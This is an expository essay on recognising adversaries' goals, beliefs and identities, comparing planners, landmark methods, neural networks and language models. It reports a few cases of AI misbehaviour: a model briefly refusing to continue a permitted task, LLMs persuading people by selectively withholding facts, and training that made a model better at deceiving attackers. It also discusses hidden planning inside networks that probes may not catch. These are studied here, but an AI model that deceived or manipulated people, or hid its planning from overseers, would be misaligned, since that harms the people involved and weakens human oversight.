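Some of this fall would happen without any bias in the older data, because solving five versions is harder than solving one. The drop is smaller in a direct comparison with the old test set. With a tenth of the actions visible, accuracy was 85 per cent on the old set and 76 per cent on the new one under the strictest rule. But accuracy here gives credit for every wrong goal the recogniser rejects, so a program that picks one wrong goal out of 20 still scores 90 per cent. The results do show that this recogniser depends a good deal on which route the agent happens to take. Abdelwahed and colleagues did not test the cost-difference method, so their results don't show how badly it would do.

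### Whose goals does the planner have?

In the payroll example, the planner receives "steal the payroll records" as an input and returns a plan with a cost of 5. The recogniser uses only the cost, to calculate a likelihood. It then does the same for extortion, and each hypothetical goal lasts only as long as the planner call. Using a planner in this way does not make the recogniser a goal-directed agent, because the system computes plans and represents somebody else's goals but doesn't choose its own outputs for their effects.

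The causal test described earlier, which checks whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences, gives one answer for the planner and another for the recogniser. If an action becomes more expensive, the planner may return a different plan, so it is goal-directed within its model, much as a chess engine is within its game. The recogniser's output is the probability of 0.95. Suppose staff disconnect the payroll server whenever this number goes above 0.9, and as a result nobody gets paid that month. The recogniser would still output 0.95, because nothing in the calculation represents the staff or what they do with the number. (As with the costs in the airport example, this could change if engineers adjusted b until staff responded as they wanted.)

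The amount of planning is also limited. People choose the goals in G, and Ramírez and Geffner gave their planners between two minutes and four hours for each recognition problem. This is close to the bounded service Drexler has in mind, even though the planner may have to search a very large number of possible attacks.

One could object that very little separates the recogniser from an attacker. The four planner calls in the example produce four attack plans, including the lowest-cost way to steal the payroll records without performing all the observed actions in the observed order. Somebody could use the planner for a real theft just by treating one of the hypothetical goals as a real one. Ramírez and Geffner present their method's ability to work with an unmodified planner as an advantage, and planners are usually used to choose actions. *Planning and Plan Recognition* (Geffner, 2011) gives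 the example of an agent that must reach a target on a known map, moving one cell at a time.

The recognition half of the system can also be used for planning. In *Planning as Goal Recognition*, Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) score partial plans by how strongly they seem to be aimed at a goal, and have a planner extend the ones that score best. Two such scoring rules improved on top-scoring planners in standard tests. Improving a recogniser's model of purposeful behaviour can therefore also make it more useful for achieving goals.

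Anyone who steals such a recogniser also gets an attack planner, which is a good reason to keep it secure. But this doesn't show that the recogniser is already an agent. If somebody enters a real goal and changes nothing else, the planner produces a plan and stops. An attack also needs network access, passwords and a program that carries out each step and replans when something fails. Engineers would have to connect all of these, and they can check whether anyone has done so. They can also run the planner on an isolated machine, fix the list of goals and pass on only the plan costs, which are all the formula uses.

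A system that does qualify as an agent is easy to recognise when goal recognition and action selection are separate steps. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a robot meant to act in ways that make its goals clear to people watching. The robot contains a model of an observer, which recognises goals by comparing the costs of two plans for each possible goal, much as Ramírez and Geffner's program does. A further step chooses, from the robot's own possible plans, the one that would give the observer the clearest idea of its goal. This step makes the robot goal-directed, because it selects actions for their effect on somebody's beliefs. Without it, the goal recogniser would still work but would no longer influence what the robot does.

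A defender may have good reasons to let a recogniser choose what to observe. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, the observer's position and direction determine whether it can see the other agent, so it has to gather information as well as interpret it. The same would be true of a network recogniser that decided which server to monitor next. Because it would choose actions for what they were likely to reveal, it would pass the causal test for agency, even if its only goal was to reduce its uncertainty about the intruder. The defender could keep the recogniser purely predictive by leaving that choice to an analyst, but the investigation would be slower.

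## Can a trained network recognise goals without running a planner?

The planner-based method is slow because it must rerun its planner for every alert. An experienced analyst can often guess what an intruder is after without working through any plans. A neural network trained on enough past attacks might do the same in a fraction of a second.

Geffner (2018) argued in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* that neural networks and other learners could not replace planners in "a general, domain-independent account of goal recognition", even though goal recognition is a classification task, which usually suits learners. He divided AI programs into learners, which extract a rule from examples and can then apply it quickly, and solvers, such as planners, which need no examples and work out each answer from a description of the problem. Elsewhere in the paper, he explained that a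 learner can deal with a new problem only if it has experience of related ones. A planner needs only a description of the available actions to work in any domain.

A trained network could therefore recognise goals very well on one company's computers without contradicting Geffner. His claim is about unfamiliar domains, such as a factory's control system when the model was trained only on data from office computers. Defenders have to care about unfamiliar domains because the attacker chooses where to attack.

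### Counting landmarks

Amortised inference means doing the heavy computation once, in training or preparation, so that each later answer takes little computation. It doesn't require a neural network. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019), Ramon Pereira, Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi do it with landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must pass through. For example, an intruder who wants the payroll records has to read the payroll database, whatever route they take.

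Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning. A program can find many of them much faster by working on a simplified version of the problem, in which actions make new facts true but never make old ones false. It does this once for each goal before recognition starts, and then only has to record which landmarks the agent reaches.

*The More the Merrier?!* (2020) describes two ways to score a candidate goal from the landmarks the agent has reached. The completion score is the proportion of the goal's landmarks reached. The uniqueness score gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share. Suppose the defender has found four landmarks for payroll theft and four for extortion, and the uniqueness score counts a landmark that both goals share as half.

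| Landmark | Weight | Theft | Extortion | Seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid login | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator rights | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payroll database read | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data copied outside | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Backups deleted | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Disks encrypted | 1 | No | Yes | No |

Theft has a completion score of 3/4 and extortion 2/4. Their uniqueness scores are 2/3 and 1/3. This gap is wider because the login and the administrator rights are weak evidence of which crime this is.

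Both scores are relative to how much a goal requires. In one of Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi's examples, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell "red", "bed" or "sad". It has reached landmarks worth 3.66 towards each of "red" and "sad". But the landmarks for "red" total 6.33 and those for "sad" total 8.33, so "red" scores 0.58 and "sad" scores 0.44, and the program correctly picks "red".

These scores measure progress and aren't probabilities. They also ignore some evidence that the planner-based method uses. If an intruder takes a detour that makes no sense for a thief, the planner-based method counts it against theft, but the landmark score for theft doesn't change.

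That can be an advantage when the defender's model is wrong. Suppose an unknown software flaw lets the thief read the payroll database without administrator rights. Those rights were never a true landmark, because they were needed only in every plan the model contained. Theft loses the tick for administrator rights and falls to 1.5/3, or 0.5, while extortion falls to 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Theft still comes first, whereas a similar flaw led the planner-based method to favour extortion.

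### Training on a planner's answers

*Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) describes GRNet, a system that does more of the work in advance. GRNet takes in only the names of the observed actions, without a description of what the actions do or a starting state. For every fact that could be part of a goal, a neural network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and GRNet adds up the scores of the facts in each candidate goal. In one example, an agent picks up block C, puts it on B and picks up F. The candidate goal of having C on B and F on C scores 1.017 (1.000 for the first fact and 0.017 for the second), while a rival goal involving blocks G and H scores 0.003.

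Chiari and colleagues used a planner to create the training examples. For each of six domains, they generated random problems, solved them with the planner and kept between 30 and 70 per cent of the actions in each plan. This gave them 55,000 examples per domain, each with a known goal. They then compared GRNet with a landmark-based recogniser on new problems. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six domains.

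| Share of actions visible | Landmarks | GRNet |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39–69% | 53–77% |
| 50% | 53–83% | 69–90% |
| 70% | 76–90% | 83–96% |

GRNet was more accurate in every domain at every level, and took 0.06 seconds per problem, compared with 1.16 seconds for the other method. It can answer without running a planner because the planner was run beforehand. Chiari and colleagues themselves describe the method as a combination of the two approaches.

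GRNet fits Geffner's claim quite well. It needs separate training for each domain, and it cannot handle facts or actions that were missing from the training data. If the company installs a new server, for example, the network cannot handle logins to it. GRNet also needs many training examples. In a satellite domain, accuracy fell below 40 per cent when Chiari and colleagues used only a fifth of the training set. A fifth is still 11,000 examples, and few defenders have records of that many attacks with known goals. They could generate artificial examples with a planner, but then they would need an action model again.

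Later systems adapt more easily. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) trains a network to rate two sequences of actions as similar when they serve the same goal. The defender can add a new goal by supplying a single example of somebody pursuing it. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) does not need a hand-written action model. It uses reinforcement learning to train a set of policies, or rules for choosing actions, and judges the candidate goals by comparing observed behaviour with those policies. A defender who applied this method to network attacks would be training attackers, at least in simulation, so the policies would need as much protection as an attack planner.

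*General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats recognition as a series of problems in which both the goals and the domain can change. The program still adapts to each domain before attempting recognition.

The closest test of a network in wholly unfamiliar domains comes from planning rather than goal recognition. *GADAR* (2026) describes a network that chooses actions in domains left out of its training. It solved between 4 and 68 per cent of the problems, depending on the domain. The network receives a description of the domain with each problem, and its performance depends heavily on the form of that description. Another version, given the full description in a form it couldn't use as well, solved an average of 0.6 per cent. These results suggest that Geffner was too pessimistic about learners in general, but a planner wouldn't normally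 do so badly just because a domain was new to it.

### Habits that no plan requires

Learned models can pick up evidence that a planner misses. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of somebody who drinks two beers in front of the television and then gets up. The planner-based method can't use the beer as evidence, because drinking isn't a step in any efficient plan for using the toilet. It can't distinguish the toilet from the shower until the person has almost arrived. Wilken and colleagues added a simple statistical model of which facts tend to accompany which goals. They set its probabilities by hand, and the combined system ranked the toilet first after the person's first step.

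They then tested the idea on recordings of people cooking one of five recipes. Ramírez and Geffner's method became less accurate once the program had seen more than a fifth of the actions, because the planner could no longer find good plans within its limit of 340 seconds. A faster planner-based method did better. The statistical model was more accurate than this faster method over roughly the first 10 to 20 per cent of the actions, and less accurate after that. When the statistical model had at least three recordings to learn from, a weighted average of the two did about as well as the better one throughout. A neural network of the same general type as GRNet's never exceeded 25 per cent accuracy on these recordings, where guessing would give 20 per cent.

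Intruders also have habits. A gang might always use the same file-copying tool, or work only at weekends, even though its plan requires neither. A model trained on past cases could use such habits to identify the gang's usual goal early, and a planner could take over as the attack became more specific. This would not help against a gang that had never attacked before.

### Language models without special training

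A large language model might not need separate training for each domain, because its training text already covers so many. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four standard domains: stacking blocks, activities on a campus, deliveries by truck and robots working at a dock. The models received no examples of solved problems, which is what "zero-shot" means.

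Each prompt described the available actions, the starting state, the candidate goals (about 14 on average) and the observed actions. The model had to give every goal a likelihood, return the most likely goal or goals, and then explain its reasoning. Gusmão and colleagues ran 429 problems at each level of visibility, from 10 to 70 per cent of the actions, and 163 with every action visible. The table shows how often the true goal was among those returned.

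| Share of actions visible | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| 30% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, seems to beat landmarks easily when little is visible. GPT-4o ended up about where it had started, after doing worse in between. A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned nothing usable and reached only 24.5 per cent with every action visible. (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi proved that their scores always rank the true goal highest when the observer sees every action without error. The landmark program in this test still missed two of the 28 dock problems with everything visible, so the guarantee didn't fully carry over.)

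Accuracy overstates the performance of a model that returns many tied goals. A program that always returned all 14 candidates would score 100 per cent without narrowing down the adversary's goal. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned, so one right goal in a set of five scores 0.2. With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark program.

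When a tenth of the actions were visible, the landmark method reached 39.4 per cent precision, compared with 27.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, 16.4 for GPT-4o and 14.9 for GPT-5.4. Picking goals at random would score about 10 per cent, given the number of candidates in each domain, so the observed actions helped GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 very little. When all the actions were visible, GPT-OSS-20B overtook the landmark method, with 94.2 per cent against 89.1.

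The prompt may have hurt the models' performance. It didn't mention that some of the agent's actions could be missing, so a partial record could look like an impossible sequence. Qwen sometimes pointed this out and refused to go on, and GPT-OSS-20B once responded by giving every goal the same score. A defender could avoid this by telling the model that the log has gaps.

Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time. One possible reason is that it did more work before answering, producing between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The test didn't vary how long each model could reason, so this is untested. GPT-OSS-20B's explanations often described working out which facts the observed actions had made true, then counting how many belonged to each goal, which is quite close to ticking off landmarks.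 However, it wrote these explanations after the scores, so they may not describe how it reached them.

If the extra reasoning did make the difference, GPT-OSS-20B did much of the computation while working on each problem, rather than just retrieving an answer learned in training. It took around 100 seconds or more per problem on the test machine, compared with about three seconds for the landmark program. A model that reasons at such length can also work through possible plans in words, even without a separate planner.

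GPT-OSS-20B still counts against a strict reading of Geffner's claim, because it did well in several domains without special training for any of them. But they were all standard domains, and stacking blocks is very common in the text that language models train on. Earlier researchers had found that language models became much worse at planning when the names of actions and objects were disguised. Gusmão and colleagues left that test of goal recognition for future work. Models newer than GPT-5.4 now exist, so these scores, which come from four models in the spring of 2026, could be well below what the best current model would achieve.

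### Predicting an agent that plans

A defender who knows the intruder's goal may still want to know the next few moves. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The researchers trained several kinds of agent to play, then trained separate networks to predict each agent's next five moves. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right.

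One of the agents, MuZero, searches through possible futures before every move. A predictor that saw only the current position and move was right 40 per cent of the time. When Chung and colleagues also gave it the line of play that MuZero had explored most, accuracy rose to 87 per cent. Access to the internal activity of agents without an explicit planner improved predictions only moderately.

With those agents, running the agent itself in a learned model of the game and watching what it did worked much better. These predictions were even more accurate than the ones based on MuZero's plans, as long as the model of the game was good. Chung and colleagues then deliberately made the model worse by shrinking it, making it ignore a quarter of the agent's moves, or displaying the player in slightly the wrong place. Predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than predictions from plans.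 A plan can still be informative when the model used to make it is slightly wrong, but a simulated agent may reach situations it never encountered in training and start behaving differently.

Chung and colleagues assumed that the observer knows the agent's policy and can see its inner computations. A defender rarely knows an intruder's policy or sees its computations, and usually has an incomplete picture of the network as well. The defender is therefore left with something like the 40 per cent case, where the predictor had still learned from 50,000 moves by the same agent. The defender might do better against an automated attack built from public software, since anyone can run a copy of it, but the attacker could undermine this advantage by changing the software or its instructions.

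### Plans inside the network

A network without a separate planner can still plan, because it might carry out a search inside its layers that it learned during training. Researchers have looked for this kind of search mostly in networks that play games, where they can compare what the network finds with the best line of play.

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with an explicit search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network chooses a move in one pass, without trying out continuations on a board, and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

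They used activation patching. For each puzzle, they ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied its internal values for a single square, and put these into a run on the original position. If the network then became much less confident in the right move, that square had held information the network needed. One of the most important squares was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Patching it was enough to cut a 50 per cent probability for the right move to about 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the first move, no other square had nearly as large an effect. A simple probe, a small model trained to read the network's internal values, could also identify the second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

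So the network was looking ahead in these positions and using the results. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network does it everywhere. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process information up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varied a lot with the position.

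The Sokoban evidence is in some ways stronger, because researchers have changed a network's plan and seen its behaviour change. The network learned by trial and error and has no built-in planner. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the network's internal state contains a plan, which it improves with each round of internal computation. The network sometimes moves in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changes 60 per cent faster during these detours than at other times. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found signs of planning even in a less capable version of the network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the mechanism through the network's parts and reports that showing the network the opening position ten times before it moves improves its solve rate by 4.7 per cent.

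All of these networks choose moves, and none of the experiments looked for plans inside a goal recogniser. A network trained to predict clever attackers could plausibly learn to work out their plans, since that would make its predictions more accurate. As with the planner-based recogniser, computing plans wouldn't be enough to make it a goal-directed agent.

Leela's network shows how close the two cases can be. It is trained to predict which moves an explicit search will examine most, and looking ahead improves its predictions. By itself the network is a predictor, and it becomes a player when somebody makes the move it rates highest. However, the training games come from Leela playing against itself, using a search that favours moves likely to win, so the training loop as a whole selects for winning. An intent recogniser trained on a fixed record of past attacks would have no such loop.

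Planning inside a network is harder to supervise than planning in a separate program, because engineers can restrict the separate program's goals and outputs. To supervise planning inside a network, they have to use probes, which detect only what someone has thought to look for.

A successful probe may not reveal what the network will output, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's network had the right move at an intermediate layer and then dropped it. Its look-ahead was working normally. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the part of the network that predicts who will win rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move the network chose. The later layers had shifted towards safer play, which is sensible in most games but wrong when the solution is a sacrifice. When Sandmann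 and colleagues pushed the network's internal values away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. An intent recogniser trained mostly on routine break-ins could similarly identify an unusual attack internally and then report a common one.

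## Can language models work out what an attacker believes?

A recogniser can have the right goal on its list and still misidentify an intruder's goal if the intruder is wrong about the network. Suppose the company has set up a decoy server named "payroll-archive" that holds only invented records. Someone logged in as the accounts employee finds it, spends an hour obtaining administrator rights on it and copies everything, but never touches the real payroll database, which is on another machine.

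This is useless for stealing the payroll, but it makes sense for a thief who thinks the decoy is real. Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser, which assumes that intruders know the true state of the network, would count the hour as evidence against theft. It would also be poor at predicting the next move. A thief who thinks the job is done will leave, while one who has spotted the trick may start looking for the real database. To tell them apart, the defender has to work out what the intruder believes as well as what they want.

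### Working backwards from actions to beliefs

The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed an account of how people do this, which they named Bayesian theory of mind. It starts from a model of rational action, which gives the probability that somebody with belief b and goal g would take action a. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

P(b, g | a) ∝ P(a | b, g) P(b, g).

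The observer infers the belief and the goal together, because an action rarely reveals either one alone. In one well-known example, a student walks past a Korean food truck, goes round a building to check a second parking space, finds a Lebanese truck there and returns to the Korean one. Observers conclude that the student wanted a Mexican truck and thought it might be round the corner, even though no Mexican truck ever appears.

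The same reasoning works for the decoy. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be a thief or a tester the company hired, and that either would mistake the decoy for a real server with probability 0.8. A thief copies the files with probability 0.9 if fooled and 0.1 if not. A tester samples files from many servers, so copies these with probability 0.2 whether fooled or not.

| Intruder | Prior | Chance of copying | After the copying |
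|---|---|---|---|
| Thief, thinks the decoy is real | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Thief, knows it is fake | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Tester, thinks the decoy is real | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Tester, knows it is fake | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The probability of theft rises from 0.5 to 0.79. If the program had assumed that the intruder knows everything the defender knows, only the second and fourth rows would have counted, and the probability would have fallen to 0.33.

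This extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. If an intruder could be right or wrong about each of ten servers, there are 1,024 possible sets of beliefs to consider for every goal, and the beliefs change whenever the intruder sees something new. Somebody also has to write the model of rational action.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, describes ToMnet, a neural network that watches many artificial agents and learns to predict what each will do. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes its two main parts. A "character net" summarises an agent's past behaviour, and a "prediction net" uses the summary to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. The summary captures how that agent differs from the general patterns stored in the network's weights.

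Some of the agents could see only part of their world, so they could be wrong about the rest. ToMnet's predictions came to account for these false beliefs without any instruction to do so, and Rabinowitz and colleagues could also train the model to report them explicitly. That training is harder for a defender to copy, because researchers can look inside an artificial agent to check what it believes, but a record of past break-ins usually shows only what the intruders did.

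### Small changes to familiar stories

Language models learn from a huge amount of text about people who are mistaken, so they might infer beliefs without a hand-written model or special training. The usual test is a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and then somebody moves it to a box. When she returns, she will look in the basket because she doesn't know about the move.

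In 2023 and 2024, Michal Kosinski and others reported that language models did well on written versions of this test. Tomer Ullman and others then slightly changed the stories and found that accuracy dropped sharply. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) write in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* that the critics suspected models were relying on common patterns in the stories rather than representing what the characters think.

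Newer models handle such changes better. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote 14 new items based on Ullman's changes, so that models couldn't rely on remembered answers. They tested four models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude. On ten of the items, these models scored between 8.5 and 10 out of 10. Claude with its reasoning switched off scored 7.

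On the other four items, every model scored zero except GPT-5, which got half marks on two. In one of these items, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should notice it when he comes back. Claude described the story as a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. Fourteen items are too few to say how common such mistakes are, but this one would matter if a model had to judge whether a decoy had fooled an intruder. If the fake records all have the same creation date and the intruder has just listed the files, a model that expects decoys to fool people may miss that this intruder now knows the records are fake.

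*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on a much larger set of more than 8,000 questions, of 46 types. It also reports uneven abilities, with persistent weaknesses in particular areas.

### Knowing what somebody knows

A model that correctly states what an intruder believes may still fail to use that belief in a prediction. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested for this failure with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, and whether she will pay or report it. It is then told that she paid, and asked whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each question. The table shows five of the 21 models, including GPT-5, which a later version of the paper added.

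| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50 per cent suggest a consistent error rather than guesswork. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Even after reasoning step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. That prediction relies on information that the reader has but the neighbour doesn't. The same mistake would lead a model to predict that a thief will avoid the decoy because the defender knows it is fake.

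Gu and colleagues partly fixed the error by putting the first question, along with the model's own answer, into the prompt for the later ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour, and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on reasonableness. GPT-4o also improved greatly on behaviour, to 82.8 per cent, but reached only 42.2 per cent on reasonableness. Telling the models to think step by step helped less. They tested only three models, all older than GPT-5.

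A defender could automate the reminder with a scaffold, which is ordinary code that controls what a model is asked and how its answers are used. The scaffold would first ask the model whether the intruder could know that the server is fake, then include the answer when asking what the intruder will do next.

### Using beliefs to change somebody's mind

Using a belief to influence someone is a step beyond inferring it. Moore and colleagues tested this with a game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The target starts out preferring proposal C and is missing four facts. If the target learned all four, it would choose B. The persuader wants A, and can get it by revealing the right two facts and withholding the others. The right two depend on what the target already knows and values.

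In the first version, the target was a program that chose strictly by its assigned values. It answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing. The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in one condition, and had to ask in the other. When this information was visible, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 78 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for human players. When it was hidden, human players succeeded 29 per cent of the time, and o1-preview did not do significantly better than the researchers' 10 per cent baseline for chance.

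In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with a newer model, o3. They then replaced the program with people, who either played a role with assigned values or acted on their own views.

| Target | Persuader | Mind hidden | Mind visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
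| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own views | People | 37% | 54% |

When the program's mental state was hidden, o3 on average revealed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while people revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1. So o3 tended to reveal information before finding out what the target needed to hear. Moore and colleagues think o3 may lack a causal model of how beliefs produce actions, but they acknowledge other explanations, including weak multi-step planning and a target that gave it unusually little information.

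o3 needed to find out less when its targets were human. In the role-playing version, it asked only 0.4 questions per game when the target's mental state was hidden, yet it won about half the time. The same messages would have won only 2 per cent of those games with the program as the target. (The 94 per cent figure is based on only 18 games.) People may volunteer what they want, and may go along with a proposal that has no downside for them, so being persuasive is poor evidence that a model has understood the other person. Like the program, intruders don't usually volunteer their plans, but unlike the program, they don't answer questions honestly.

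A later test without conversation gave a more favourable result. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to create beliefs by controlling what characters see. To make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, a model might show her the basket, send her out of the room and then move the marble. This is quite close to setting up a decoy. The researchers also turned each task into questions about a finished story, so they could compare acting with answering. Their counts give the following success rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

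| Model | Answering | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Of the six models tested, only GPT-5 beat the human participants. But the task was easier than MindGames because the model directed everything that happened, the characters always obeyed, and nobody started with beliefs the model had to discover. GPT-5's result shows that it could plan around beliefs it could keep track of, much as o3 could when it could see the target's mental state.

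### Estimating what an adversary believes

*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested models against an attacker whose beliefs they had to discover. The attacker, played by Gemini 3 Flash, tries to get private information out of a chatbot, such as which team an employee named Diana works in. It may already know part of the answer, perhaps her division. The defending chatbot doesn't know what the attacker knows, and has to leave it believing a false answer. A lie that contradicts something the attacker already knows will arouse suspicion. Both sides write down their estimates at every turn, so the researchers can compare the attacker's stated beliefs, including false ones, with the defender's guesses.

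Gemini 3 Pro identified what the attacker knew at the start in 48.9 per cent of conversations, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49.8 per cent. Their turn-by-turn estimates were about as accurate. When the attacker had some prior knowledge, Gemini fooled it 34.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 26.7 per cent. When the attacker bluffed about what it knew, Gemini's accuracy about prior knowledge fell to 24.7 per cent.

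These attackers were language models in a conversation, with a well-defined list of things they could know. A defender watching a network has to infer beliefs from commands instead. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) comes closer to that setting, with experiments that aimed to manipulate attackers' reasoning on a simulated network. Its measurements include how long attackers took to seek higher privileges after logging in to a machine, which helps show whether a trick changed their behaviour. To test the decoy case directly, researchers would need to give a language model the attacker's commands and ask whether the attacker thought the server was real.

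### Does the gap favour either side?

Gu and colleagues found a gap between stating what Mary knows and predicting what she will do. Both are kinds of prediction, and neither requires the model to influence her, so the gap gives little support to the view that a defender needs a goal-directed agent. Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer almost closed the gap in predicting behaviour.

MindGames gives that view better support. o3 could use the target's beliefs when it knew them, but it was poor at finding them out, which required choosing what to ask. A defender may face the same problem if the intruder's actions so far fit several beliefs. Changing a file on the decoy and watching whether the intruder returns for it could show which one the intruder holds. The defender could let an analyst choose such a probe, just as an analyst could choose which server to monitor, as long as the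 intruder stays long enough.

Xiao and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, with a reward only for correctly estimating what the attacker had known at the start. Its accuracy rose from 36.0 to 53.3 per cent, and its success at fooling attackers with prior knowledge rose from 13.2 to 40.6 per cent, although the reward didn't depend on fooling anyone. The prompt had told the model to mislead the attacker all along, so training made it better at a task it already had. But the model chose its own probes, and the reward covered whole conversations. Replies that drew information out of the attacker made a correct estimate more likely, so training could select replies for their effect on the attacker even though it rewarded only accuracy.

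Training a model to estimate beliefs from recorded conversations would not reward it for drawing information out of anyone, because nothing it wrote could change what the attacker said next. The model would have to rely on what the attacker had already revealed.

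## Can prediction alone say who attacked and why?

Attribution seems to be a good task for a purely predictive system. By the time investigators ask who attacked a company, the intruder has usually gone, and the investigators' conclusions cannot change what the logs contain.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as reducing uncertainty at three levels, and reject the idea that an attack is either attributable or not. The tactical level covers how the attack worked, including the software and the traces it left. The operational level covers what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. The strategic level covers who was responsible and what they wanted. After a payroll theft, an investigator might be almost certain which tool copied the database and fairly confident that a criminal gang used it, but have little idea whether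 somebody hired the gang.

### Matching tools and false flags

Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that gang A was responsible, then finds a tool on the server that gang A has used before. Gang A would leave this tool behind with probability 0.9. Any other attacker would leave it with probability 0.01, perhaps after buying it from the same seller. By Bayes' rule, the probability that gang A was responsible rises to

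(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96.

The figure of 0.01 applies only if nobody is trying to frame gang A. A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants to make somebody else look responsible, and even a moderate chance of one makes the tool much less informative.

| Chance that another attacker leaves the tool | Probability of gang A |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% |

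The best-known tools are the most obvious ones to plant, so a tool may become weaker evidence after investigators publish a report about it.

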